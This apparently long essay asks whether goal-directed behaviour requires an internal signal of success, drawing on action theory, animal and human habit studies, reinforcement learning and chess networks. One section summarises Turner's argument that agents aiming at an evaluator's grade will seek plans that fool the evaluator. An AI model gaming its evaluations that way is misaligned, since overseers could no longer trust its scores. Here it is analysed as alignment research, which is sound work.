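Davidson held that a movement counts as an action partly because of what causes it, typically a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He also found a problem for this view. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen by themselves. The desire and the belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose.

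Harry Frankfurt proposed a different approach in *The Problem of Action* (1978). According to Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013), Frankfurt thought that action depends on whether the person guides the movement while it happens. A movement is purposive if some mechanism is ready to compensate for anything that would interfere with it. A purposive movement is an action if the person guides it, rather than a mechanism like the one that widens the pupils in dim light.

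Someone can guide a thing without doing anything to it. Frankfurt's example is a driver who is coasting downhill and never touches the controls because he is happy with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control and suggests that it might consist in having an ability, whether or not the driver uses it.

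This shows that guidance doesn't require corrections, but it may still require a signal. The driver is presumably satisfied because he is watching the road. Similarly, when the room is at exactly 20 degrees, the feedback heater gives no heat, but its sensor is still working.

Frankfurt adds that a mechanism may be ready to act even if no feedback ever triggers it. This could mean that the mechanism measures continuously and detects no error, or that it measures nothing until something goes wrong. As an example of the second, suppose the driver shuts his eyes on a straight road with a rumble strip along each edge. While the car stays in its lane, nothing in him varies with the car's position. If a tyre touched a strip, the noise would make him open his eyes and steer, and he could correct the car's course in time if the verge were wide enough.

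Readiness doesn't require continuous measurement, but it does require a working detector, because a driver who could neither hear nor feel the strip would not be ready to correct the car's course. A working detector responds when the car is leaving its lane and stays silent otherwise. So even the driver with his eyes shut has an internal signal of success in the broad sense, although the signal has only two values. Frankfurt's account therefore fits premise 3 quite well, since a person who is ready to correct a movement must have some way to register that it needs correcting.

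Frankfurt's account doesn't explain how the copier can be aiming at ten copies. He guides his hand and would adjust if the pen slipped, but he can't tell whether the writing reaches the bottom sheet, so his guidance doesn't extend to the tenth copy even though his goal does. This isn't a serious problem for Frankfurt, who was trying to explain what makes a movement an action, not what makes an outcome a goal.

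### Guidance in the laboratory

Readiness to intervene may also be too weak a condition for action. A person absorbed in a book could take control of their breathing at any moment, but they usually leave it to their body. If being able to intervene were enough, every one of those breaths would count as an action, which would be odd.

Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, looks to psychology for something more definite. A macaque searching a bush for raspberries guides its attention from place to place. If a bright object suddenly appears, it captures the monkey's attention without the monkey's guidance. Buehler argues that the difference lies in central executive control, a set of functions that coordinate the rest of the mind. They switch between tasks, keep relevant memories active and suppress distractions.

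In one experiment that Buehler describes, people memorised a colour and then did both a visual search and a memory test. The memorised colour influenced where they looked during the search. This effect doubled when they couldn't predict which task would come first and had to keep both goals in mind. The experimenters attributed this to the executive system giving resources to both memories. In another study, people who did sums or produced random numbers while searching looked at distractors more often, which suggests that ignoring distractors uses the same resources.

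On this account, guidance is an ongoing activity, not just an unused ability. The coasting driver is plausibly guiding the car if he is paying attention to the road, even if his hands never move. A reader who isn't thinking about breathing isn't guiding it.

But the process that has to be going on need not measure success. In the macaque's search, the executive system keeps an image of a berry active, and this image helps determine where the monkey looks next. The search ends when something in view matches the image closely enough, so it does have a completion test. But holding the image and comparing it with the scene are different operations. The copier can keep the idea of ten legible copies in mind, and ignore the telephone while he writes, without having anything to compare it with.

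Buehler presents this as a way to sharpen the notion of guidance, not to define it. The evidence is about visual attention in primates, and Buehler only conjectures that some central structure plays a similar role in all agents.

### Movements too fast to correct

Some actions are over before the agent could adjust them. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley objects that Frankfurt's account leaves out these "point-and-shoot" actions, such as a frog catching a fly with its tongue. Kelley proposes that an action is any movement the mover controls, and treats guidance by a compensating mechanism as one form of control. Kelley also avoids calling actions in general "goal-directed", because the phrase suggests a feedback mechanism that action doesn't need.

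A baseball batter is a human example. The pitcher stands 60 feet 6 inches away, and a ball travelling at 90 miles an hour covers that distance in less than half a second. The batter has to start swinging before the ball arrives and can do little to change the last part of the swing.

The best defense of Frankfurt is that the person guides a larger action, or guides how the movement is set up. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) describe a great hitter's control as extending from his stance, through watching the pitcher and locating the ball, to the swing. He can shift his feet or decide not to swing. This control distinguishes a swing from a muscle spasm, even if nobody could correct the swing's final moments.

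I think that is a good account of what makes the swing an action, but it doesn't give the batter information about the outcome. His signals are about his stance and the approaching ball, and he uses them to set the movement, like the snake aiming at the frog. If he made a small error late in the swing, he would miss and have no chance to correct it.

### Knowing without looking

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know, without observing themselves, what they are doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry explains that I need to look at the board to know what someone else is writing on it, but not to know what I am writing. If she was right, the copier might seem to have an internal signal of success after all.

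An agent's knowledge of what they are doing, as Anscombe understood it, works differently from a signal. In her book *Intention* (1957), a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Anscombe compared an agent's knowledge to the shopper's list, which sets a standard for the action. An error signal also needs a record of what happened, like the detective's list, to compare with that standard. A person who writes their name with an empty pen may know what they are doing, but they have to look at the page to find out that it is blank.

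The main objection to Anscombe is that the copier doesn't know he is making ten copies. Philosophers long regarded this example as decisive, but her defenders now distinguish two versions of it. A copier who can check his work and make more copies may know he is making ten, just as someone can know they are crossing a road before they reach the other side. A copier with only one attempt doesn't know, but the defenders say his success would depend too much on luck to be intentional. Michael Thompson compares him to someone buying a lottery ticket.

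Shepherd and Carter answer with a case in which success depends more on skill. In 2003 Albert Pujols had a batting average of .359, meaning he got a hit in about 36 per cent of his official attempts, while the average player managed .263. His hits were usually no accident, and Shepherd and Carter think he got them intentionally. But he failed nearly two times in three, so he had a poor basis for knowing during an attempt that he was succeeding. They conclude that intentional action is compatible with a much higher risk of failure than knowledge is.

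The argument about luck matters less for goals than for intentional action. Even if the one-shot copier doesn't make his copies intentionally, he is still aiming to make them. Similarly, people buy lottery tickets in order to win, even though nearly all of them lose.

Davidson kept part of Anscombe's claim. He thought an agent must know what he is doing under some description, but need not know it under every description that makes it intentional. The copier knows he is writing, and the testator knows he is making a will.

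### What the copier still has

The copier and the testator show that a person can have a goal without learning the outcome, so premise 2 is false at least for people. But both men have option scores, so their cases don't show that a goal can exist with no internal signal of success.

Suppose the copier thinks that pressing lightly would give him a 5 per cent chance of making ten legible copies, and pressing hard a 40 per cent chance. He can choose to press hard without believing that it will work. The testator might prefer a trust to a lump sum because he expects his children to spend a lump sum too quickly. These expectations influence what each man does, even though neither will learn whether his was right.

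Davidson's own account of choice includes something similar. Wanting something sweet gives a person a reason to eat a particular sweet, but the sweet might also be poisonous. To eat it intentionally, the person has to judge that eating it is desirable overall, not just in one respect. Davidson puts no weight on the word "judgement" and suggests that this overall judgement may be the action itself, in which case it isn't a score that precedes the action. The weighing of reasons beforehand is closer to such a score.

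Both men also know what would count as success. The copier could tell a legible sheet from an illegible one if someone handed him the stack. The testator will never see how his children fare, but he knows the difference between providing for them and leaving them destitute, and he chooses the terms of the will accordingly.

Someone may seem to have stopped rating their options and still be able to recognise failure. A clerk who has filled in carbon forms for thirty years may press hard without considering any other way to write, yet he would still recognise a spoiled copy. If he presses just as hard on a single sheet, it is doubtful that he is still doing it for the sake of the copies. If he eases off whenever there is nothing underneath, we are more inclined to say that he is.

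## Policies that act without estimating how well they are doing

A clerk who fills in multi-copy forms out of habit sees the stack in front of him and presses hard, without comparing ways to write or predicting how the copies will turn out. Many organisms and computer programs seem to act this way all the time. They respond to what they observe, so they aren't open-loop, but they have no obvious scores for their options or estimates of their success. Some of them still reach particular outcomes very reliably.

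### A woodlouse and a bacterium

Woodlice dry out easily, and they gather in damp places. In the 1930s, the zoologist Donald Gunn found that a woodlouse spends less time walking and more time standing still when the air is damp. It doesn't have to know where the damp places are or head towards them to end up there.

Suppose 60 woodlice wander at random in a box with a dry half and a damp half, and on average they move three times as fast in the dry half. If there are 30 in each half, three will leave the dry half for every one that leaves the damp half. The numbers settle when equally many cross in each direction, with 45 woodlice in the damp half and 15 in the dry half.

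The bacterium *E. coli* can't steer straight towards food. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. But it compares the food concentration now with that of a few seconds ago, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. If it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, it moves 30 micrometres on each run towards the food and only 20 on each run away.

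Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, tested a related bacterium by suddenly mixing it into a stronger or weaker solution of a chemical that attracts it. The new solution was the same in every direction, so the bacteria couldn't detect a difference in concentration between one end of their bodies and the other. Even so, they swam smoothly after a rise in concentration and tumbled after a fall, then gradually went back to normal.

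The bacterium therefore registers progress, whereas the woodlouse registers only how dry the air is now. In equally dry air, the woodlouse walks the same way whether it is approaching a damp log or leaving one. But its perception of dryness varies with how well placed it is, so that perception is an internal signal of success in the broad sense. The woodlouse also satisfies premise 2, that goal-directed behaviour would change if it were failing, because it keeps moving while the air is dry. A system that can observe the outcome itself can meet this condition with a very simple mechanism.

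Neither organism seems to rate its options. When a policy seems to have no evaluation, either there is none, it is hidden inside the policy, or it happened earlier, during the training or natural selection that shaped the policy. The last is the obvious answer for the woodlouse, since woodlice that kept still in dry air would have left fewer descendants, but habits are harder to classify.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

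A rat may press a lever because it expects and wants the food that follows. Or past rewards may have linked the sight of the lever to the movement of pressing, so that the rat presses without expecting anything. Psychologists use the devaluation test to separate these explanations. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant, and then measure how much the rat presses when pressing no longer produces food.

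The rat gets no food during the test because receiving the unpleasant food after pressing could weaken even a blind habit. A rat that presses less under these conditions must be using its existing knowledge that pressing led to that food and that the food is now bad. Together, these two facts give the rat an option score for pressing.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in the other. They then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and the others ill after eating the free food, so that each group developed an aversion to one of the foods. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.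 Later tests showed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general dislike of food or a memory of being ill couldn't explain the difference.

These rats had earned only about 100 rewards, 50 of them at one press each and 50 at about nine presses each. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes how Christopher Adams went on to vary the training. The numbers of presses are approximate:

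| Presses | Rewards earned | Training | Pressed less when the food was bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Food after every press | Yes |
| 500 | 500 | Food after every press | No |
| 500 | 100 | Sessions close together, over 2 days | Yes |
| 500 | 100 | Sessions spread over 10 days | No |
| 550 | 100 | No free food | Yes |
| 550 | 100 | Nine sessions of free food before the last 500 presses | No |

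The second group did press less once pressing delivered the bad food again, so the rats had learned to dislike the food, but they didn't use this knowledge when no food arrived. The number of presses can't be the whole explanation, because the other rows show that spreading out the training or giving the rats more of the food had the same effect as extra rewarded practice. Nelson also reports studies in which rats stayed sensitive to the food's value despite long training, typically when they had learned several actions for several rewards.

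Moderately trained rats didn't stop pressing entirely either. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* quotes Anthony Dickinson's suggestion that the remaining presses were habitual. It concludes that "habitual" and "goal-directed" describe processes, and both can contribute to the same action, so a rat may press partly because it wants the food and partly because the lever triggers a habit.

Even a rat that rates its actions may use an out-of-date rating. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After the rats became ill once from drinking it, they performed the second action less, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after the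 illness also performed the first action less. It seems that the illness alone didn't lower the value that guided the first action, and that the rats had to taste the sugar water again to learn that they now disliked it.

An overtrained rat may still have the knowledge it ignores. Nelson describes experiments in which overtrained rats became sensitive to the value of the food again when researchers temporarily inactivated a small region at the front of their brains. In these rats, at least, the evaluation was still there, but something had stopped it from controlling what they did.

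### Looking for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that overtraining has the same effect on people. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. The experiment had only 31 participants, and several attempts to repeat it have failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments, two of them based on Tricomi's task, and longer training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

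One difficulty is that people may keep pressing for good reasons. Someone who is full could be earning snacks to eat later, or pressing because there is nothing else to do. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tried to avoid this by using outcomes that earned people money, then making one of them cost money instead. Among 107 students, longer training didn't make behaviour any less sensitive to the change. The 36 students who adjusted their pressing relatively little also tended to rate the losing outcome as more pleasant than the others did. Some of them had probably misunderstood the instructions and were still trying to get that outcome.

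The devaluation test has a general weakness. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) point out that researchers call an action habitual when they fail to find a difference between two groups. A subject who is confused or forgetful, or who can't connect what they want with what they know, would produce the same result. That subject might simply have the wrong score for an option.

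Other methods have given some evidence of habits. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a phone game in which they could dig for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. On the third or tenth day, a full warehouse made any further gold worthless. People then opened the game much less often, but the drop was smaller on the tenth day than on the third. However, when adjustment was calculated for each person, on a scale where 1 means complete, the averages were almost the same, at 0.47 on the third day and 0.45 on the tenth.

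Time pressure may reveal habits better. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that when people responded within about a second, extra practice biased them towards the practised behaviour. The bias mostly disappeared when they took 2.5 to 3 seconds. If this is right, people with strong habits can still evaluate what they are doing, but the habitual response is often ready first.

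### What a habit might contain

On the traditional account, a habit is a link between a stimulus and a response. The reward strengthened the link and then dropped out, so the evaluation happened entirely in training. On another account, the habit contains a score. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, describe a standard kind of learning program that stores a value for each action and updates it from experience. For an action that leads straight to a reward, the rule is:

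new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Suppose α is 0.1, the food is worth 1 and the value of pressing starts at 0. After 20 rewards, the value is about 0.88. If the food then makes the rat ill somewhere away from the lever, the stored value stays at 0.88, because pressing hasn't yet led to a bad result. If pressing now delivers food worth −1, the value falls to 0.69 after one press and keeps falling. Overtrained rats behave this way both when pressing delivers the food and when it doesn't. An animal that fails the devaluation test may therefore still have an option score, but one that records only how good the action used to be.

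*Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposed a third account, in which a habit is a sequence of actions that runs open-loop. For example, deciding to go to a restaurant across the road sets off a routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out. The person evaluates the routine as a whole before starting it, but not the individual steps.

In one experiment, 15 people each played 270 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, the player pressed one of two keys and one of two slot machines appeared. Each key led to its usual machine 70 per cent of the time and to the other machine 30 per cent of the time. The player then pressed one of the two keys again and either won money or didn't.

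Suppose a player presses left, gets the machine that usually follows the right key, presses right and wins. In the next round, a player who was planning would start by pressing right, to get back to the machine where they won, while a player who was repeating a sequence would press left and then right, whichever machine appeared. After a win, players who repeated their first press also tended to repeat the second, even when facing a different machine. Separate stored values for each machine wouldn't predict this, because a win on one machine shouldn't change the value of a key on the other.

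Morris and Cushman agree that people use sequences. But when they changed the payoffs so that sequences could no longer produce the same effects as stored values, they still found signs of both. So habits probably don't all work in the same way. In a sequence, the evaluation comes before the first step, much as it does for a robot that makes a plan and carries it out blind. With stored values, the evaluation comes before every step but uses old information.

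### Working out the answer in advance

Computer programs can also either evaluate their options as they act or rely on an earlier evaluation. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules at every turn, and the other looks it up in a table. They can play every game identically, although only the first seems to be trying to win.

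A program that searches for a good move each time it plays is doing what researchers call direct optimisation. In amortised optimisation, the search is done once and its results are reused. Searching every possible game of noughts and crosses from an empty board means examining about 550,000 positions, counting a position again each time a different order of moves leads to it. A table of the results needs only 4,520 entries, one for each unfinished position. Once the table is complete, its maker can delete all the scores and keep only the moves.

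We can give these programs a version of the devaluation test. Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player's programmer can change the one line that defines a win, and the program will play well under the new rule. Like the overtrained rat, the table will not adjust to the change. It has no such line and no hidden score, so it will keep making rows of three until somebody recalculates it.

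A rule can also work well without anyone having searched for it. A robot can escape from many mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall. One commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* thought such a robot was at least somewhat goal-directed, even though it was hard to see a model of the maze in it. If the robot stops at the exit, it may have a completion test, but it doesn't register whether it is getting closer. If it starts beside a block of wall that isn't connected to the rest, it will circle the block forever.

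Trained neural networks are usually somewhere between a lookup table and a search. There are far too many chess positions to list, but a network can learn patterns that produce good moves in positions that were not in its training data. Nobody can tell from the moves alone whether those patterns are rules of thumb or include some comparison of options.

Large language models can also evaluate plans in the text they write, outside the network. Each piece of text they produce becomes part of their next input, so a model can write down several plans, list their problems and choose one, even if the network writes each word using only quick, learned responses.

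### Copying what worked

The simplest way to train a policy without rewards is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. Training penalises the network for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action, so the training signal measures how closely the network matches the demonstrator, not whether either succeeds.

In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau used this method to train a network to steer a van from camera images. A good driver rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the network saw few examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted the images so that the van seemed to be off course, and paired them with the steering that would correct it. Training on these examples taught the network to correct its own errors.

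Without such examples, a small mistake can lead to many more. Suppose a clone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step, but after its first mistake it is in unfamiliar territory and gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps, it will make about 5 mistakes on average. If it could recover immediately, the average would be 0.1. So a clone can satisfy premise 2 in familiar situations but not in others, depending on what its demonstrator showed it.

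Goal-conditioned imitation gives a policy an input that specifies its goal, which a clone trained on one task lacks. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that any series of actions is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state it ended in. A robot that knocks over a cup while trying to open a drawer has shown how to knock over a cup. The network learns to predict each action from the current state and a state reached later. After training, a user gives it a desired state, and it takes the actions that usually preceded that state.

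This network comes close to having a goal without a signal of success. It receives a description of the wanted outcome and behaves differently when that description changes, but it isn't trained to predict its chances of success or to compare actions. Because it receives both the present state and the wanted one, it could learn to calculate the difference between them, though the method doesn't require this.

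*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) introduced a network that is given a desired total reward instead of a desired state. The network learns from records of past behaviour, in which each action is paired with the total reward that followed it. If a user asks for 90 points in a game, the network predicts what a player who was about to score 90 points would do next. Once it has earned 20 points, the program usually lowers the request to 70.

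That remaining 70 is a running error signal. A scorekeeper outside the network computes it, and if the scorekeeper stopped working, the network would keep acting on a target of 90. The signal also depends on when rewards arrive. If the only reward in a game is 1 point for winning, the target stays at 1 until the game ends and gives no information about progress. Goal-conditioned imitation doesn't track remaining reward.

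The comment under *On Goal-Models* that describes acting by predicting what a winner would do also notes two limits of these systems. Nobody can necessarily ask them how likely they are to reach the goal, and they don't reliably choose the action that is most likely to reach it. A small example shows why. Suppose the players in the training records chose between two openings:

| Opening | Share of games | Wins with it | Share of all wins |
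|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| B | 90% | 30% | 75% |

Three-quarters of the winners used opening B, because most people did. A network that copies winners will therefore choose B three-quarters of the time, although A wins three times as often. It will win 45 per cent of its games, compared with 36 per cent in the records. A system with accurate scores for each opening would always choose A and win 90 per cent.

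A network like this might still be able to learn to estimate success. Chen and colleagues trained one version to predict rewards as well as actions, in a game where the player has to pick up a key in one room to open a door in another. Its forecast changed during the game depending on whether the player picked up the key. This shows that the same kind of network can learn to forecast success when trained to, but not that it does so without that training.

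### Chess without search

Chess lets researchers compare a policy that estimates its chance of winning with one that only imitates another player's moves. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on positions from 10 million games, which they had the chess program Stockfish assess. The first predicts the chance of winning after each possible move and plays the move with the highest prediction. The second predicts the chance of winning from a given position and chooses a move by comparing the positions that each one would lead to. The third predicts which move Stockfish would choose and plays it.

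The largest network, which was of the first kind, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It played "without search" in the sense that it never looked further than its next move. It still evaluated its options, because the network scored every legal move and the program played the one with the highest score. That makes it a case of selection, though with a very short search.

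Only the third kind has no explicit estimate of success. It gives each move a probability, and good moves tend to get high ones, so the probabilities can be used to roughly rank the moves within a position. But they estimate which move Stockfish would play, not how the game will go, so the least bad move in a hopeless position might get a probability of 95 per cent.

The networks that predicted a value for each move played better than the imitators. This may not show that evaluation helps, because they also had far more data. Each position gives one best move to copy but a value for every legal move, so about 530 million positions supplied some 15 billion values. After training the networks on equal amounts of data, Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the larger dataset explained much of the advantage. They also suggested that the imitator did worse partly because its training data included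 only Stockfish's top move, not how good the alternatives were.

The networks that predict values can fail to finish games they are winning easily. In such positions, many moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100 per cent, and the predictions don't show which would finish the game sooner. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it may move its pieces aimlessly and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among the top moves in these positions. The scores were high and roughly correct, but they didn't measure progress, which the bacterium does with a few molecules.

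In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched the earlier searchless chess networks with about a thirtieth of the computation, mainly by representing the board better. Other researchers have found signs that a network trained to choose moves also represents later moves, so a policy that seems only to react may contain some hidden evaluation.

### Carrying out values and chasing grades

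A system can rate its plans without having a high rating as its goal. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner distinguishes agents that carry out their values from agents that try to get a high grade from an evaluator. He gives the example of a mother who wants her child to work hard. She could raise a child who values working hard, or a child who wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work.

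The second child has a reason to look for plans that fool his mother, such as leaving a difficult book open on the desk. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find one that she would rate highly for the wrong reasons. The first child has no use for such a plan, because fooling his mother wouldn't get any work done. He may still score his options, for example by judging whether an evening in the library would help, but he uses the scores to choose a plan and doesn't aim at the scores themselves.

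The feedback heater is too simple for the distinction between aiming for a warm room and aiming for a high thermometer reading. A candle under its thermometer would bring the reading up to 20 degrees, and the heater would turn off while the room stayed cold. This doesn't show that the heater was aiming for the reading, because it has no way to look for candles. The distinction matters only in a system that can choose between changing the outcome and changing the signal.

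Critics have replied that the first child has to grade plans too. If he compares 1,000 equally good plans and misjudges each one at random, he will prefer the plan he overrates most. Considering more plans makes this worse, whether he relies on his own judgement or his mother's. Turner answers that an agent with values needn't search through every plan it can imagine. Its values also influence which plans it thinks of, and if it knows that it can be fooled, it can avoid looking for the plans most likely to fool it.

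Critics also object that this only moves the grading into training. Somebody has to reward the child for working hard before he comes to value it, and that person can make mistakes. If his mother praises him for neat homework instead, he may come to care about neatness, and he may go on caring about it long after she stops checking.

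## Which definitions of goal-directedness require a signal of success

If a child still cares about neat homework years after his mother stopped checking it, most people would say neatness is one of his goals, even though it began with her praise. They would probably be less sure about a machine with a similar history. Several definitions of agency and goal-directedness could settle such cases. Some are based on how a system behaves, some on what is inside it and some on how it came about, and this difference largely determines which signals of success they require.

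### Treating a system as if it had a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. One is the physical stance, in which we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Another is the intentional stance, in which we treat the system "as if it were a rational agent" (quoted in Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, *Agents and Devices*, 2018) and predict that it will do whatever suits its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it.

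This definition doesn't require any of the five signals. It is easier to predict a falling stone's path with Newton's laws than by supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that it is a borderline case because the physical description, "start heating when the room is too cold", is about as short as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". Their contrasting example is the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without looking ahead. A physical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while the goal description is simply that it wants to win.

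People readily take this stance towards AI systems. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. That question may have more than one answer, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. A mouse that turns left may want cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid cheese and believe it is on the right.

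Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer starts with even odds that a system is an "agent" or a "device", watches what it does, and calculates:

probability that it is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would have behaved this way, averaged over the goals it might have, and D is the corresponding probability for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. A device reacts to its situation by rules such as "turn right at a wall". An agent usually takes the best action for its goal.

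They tested this with a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. When it headed for one balloon and then switched to another, the result depended on whether the observer's hypotheses allowed agents to change goals.

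To calculate A, the observer has to work out how good every move would be from every square. The observer therefore has option scores, but the triangle has none, since the experimenters could make it follow any list of moves. A blind list of moves can therefore be almost certain to count as an agent if it happens to lead somewhere efficiently.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this approach considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might count as an agent that wants to stop the water. The paper also points out that when a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple to describe that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

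### Ending up in the same place

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still get the right answer.

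That program has internal signals of success. At each step, it calculates the error in its estimate, though it never uses this number. It uses the slope of the error to decide how to change the estimate, and stops when the slope is almost zero. But the definition doesn't require such signals. A ball in a valley is an optimising system because it rolls back to the bottom after a push, and a tree is one because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. A set of moving billiard balls is not one, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all end up.

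The definition also excludes the bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but if some gets out, nothing tends to bring it back. The system also doesn't move from a larger set of configurations to a smaller one.

All three of the electric heaters described earlier are part of optimising systems, including the one with no sensor. When it is 0 degrees outside and that heater gives 18 units, a room briefly warmed to 25 degrees will drift back to 18, because a warmer room loses heat faster. The four-state machine that orients parts blindly is also part of an optimising system if it repeats its nine steps for ever. From any of the 36 combinations of step and part orientation, the machine and part settle into the same cycle of nine combinations.

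*Defining optimization* discusses difficult cases for such definitions, such as a ball rolling downhill. It notes that people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive, and the rolling ball is neither. Flint answers that optimisation comes in degrees. If a robot is also trying to get the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with more disturbances, such as a barrier across the slope. Flint also treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class, which includes the robot but not a tree.

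Retargetability may help to pick out this narrower class. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make a robot put a vase somewhere else, but no such change to a ball will make it roll to a different place. Retargetability is plausibly part of having a goal, and it doesn't require a signal of success either. Changing the 20 in the feedforward heater's rule to 22 would give the heater a new target, but it still couldn't detect whether it had reached that target.

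Kenton and colleagues doubt that retargetability can show which part of an optimising system is the agent, because changing almost any part would affect the outcome.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system scores highly for a goal if the assumption that it is pursuing that goal makes its actions much easier to predict. For a policy π and a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome, the score is:

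MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( log₂ m(action | observations) − log₂ (1 ÷ n) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each one, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Each m is a model of how something pursuing U might behave. There is one model for each possible level of success, which is the most random policy that achieves that level. The formula uses the model that best predicts the system and measures how much better that model predicts than random guessing.

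Suppose a mouse has to turn left or right, can smell where the cheese is, and finds it on either side equally often. Each model then chooses the cheese side with some fixed probability. For a mouse that chooses it 90 per cent of the time, the best model also uses 90 per cent:

MEG = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.53 bits

This is the same as 1 minus 0.469, where 0.469 bits is the uncertainty that remains about which way the mouse will turn. Other mice score as follows:

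| Mouse | Where the cheese is | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | Random side | 1 |
| Turns at random | Random side | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | Random side | 1 |
| Blind, always turns left | Always on the left | 1 |
| Blind, always turns left | Random side | 0 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be accidental, whether they are good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for a system that does worse than chance.

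The blind mouse behaves identically in the last two rows, and only the tests differ. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that turns left out of habit looks just like one that wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the range of situations. They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings.

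The score also depends on what the analyst assumes the system can observe. Suppose the mouse always turns left, and the cheese is on the left in 51 per cent of trials. If the analyst assumes the mouse can smell the cheese, this strategy is poor and scores only about 0.0003 bits. If the analyst assumes the mouse cannot smell it, always turning left is the best available strategy and scores the full 1 bit.

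The blind machine that orients parts shows the same effect. It chooses between two actions at each of nine steps, so there are 512 possible sequences. Only the one it uses works from all four starting orientations. The machine therefore scores 9 bits, the maximum, if the analyst models it as blind, but about 1.8 bits if the analyst models it as able to see the part, because about 150 of the 512 sequences work from any given starting orientation.

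MEG doesn't require a signal of success, because the utility function is part of the analyst's hypothesis. The machine can score 9 bits even if nothing inside it varies with how well it is doing. A deterministic system can even get the highest score for the "goal" of performing the actions it performs, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text.

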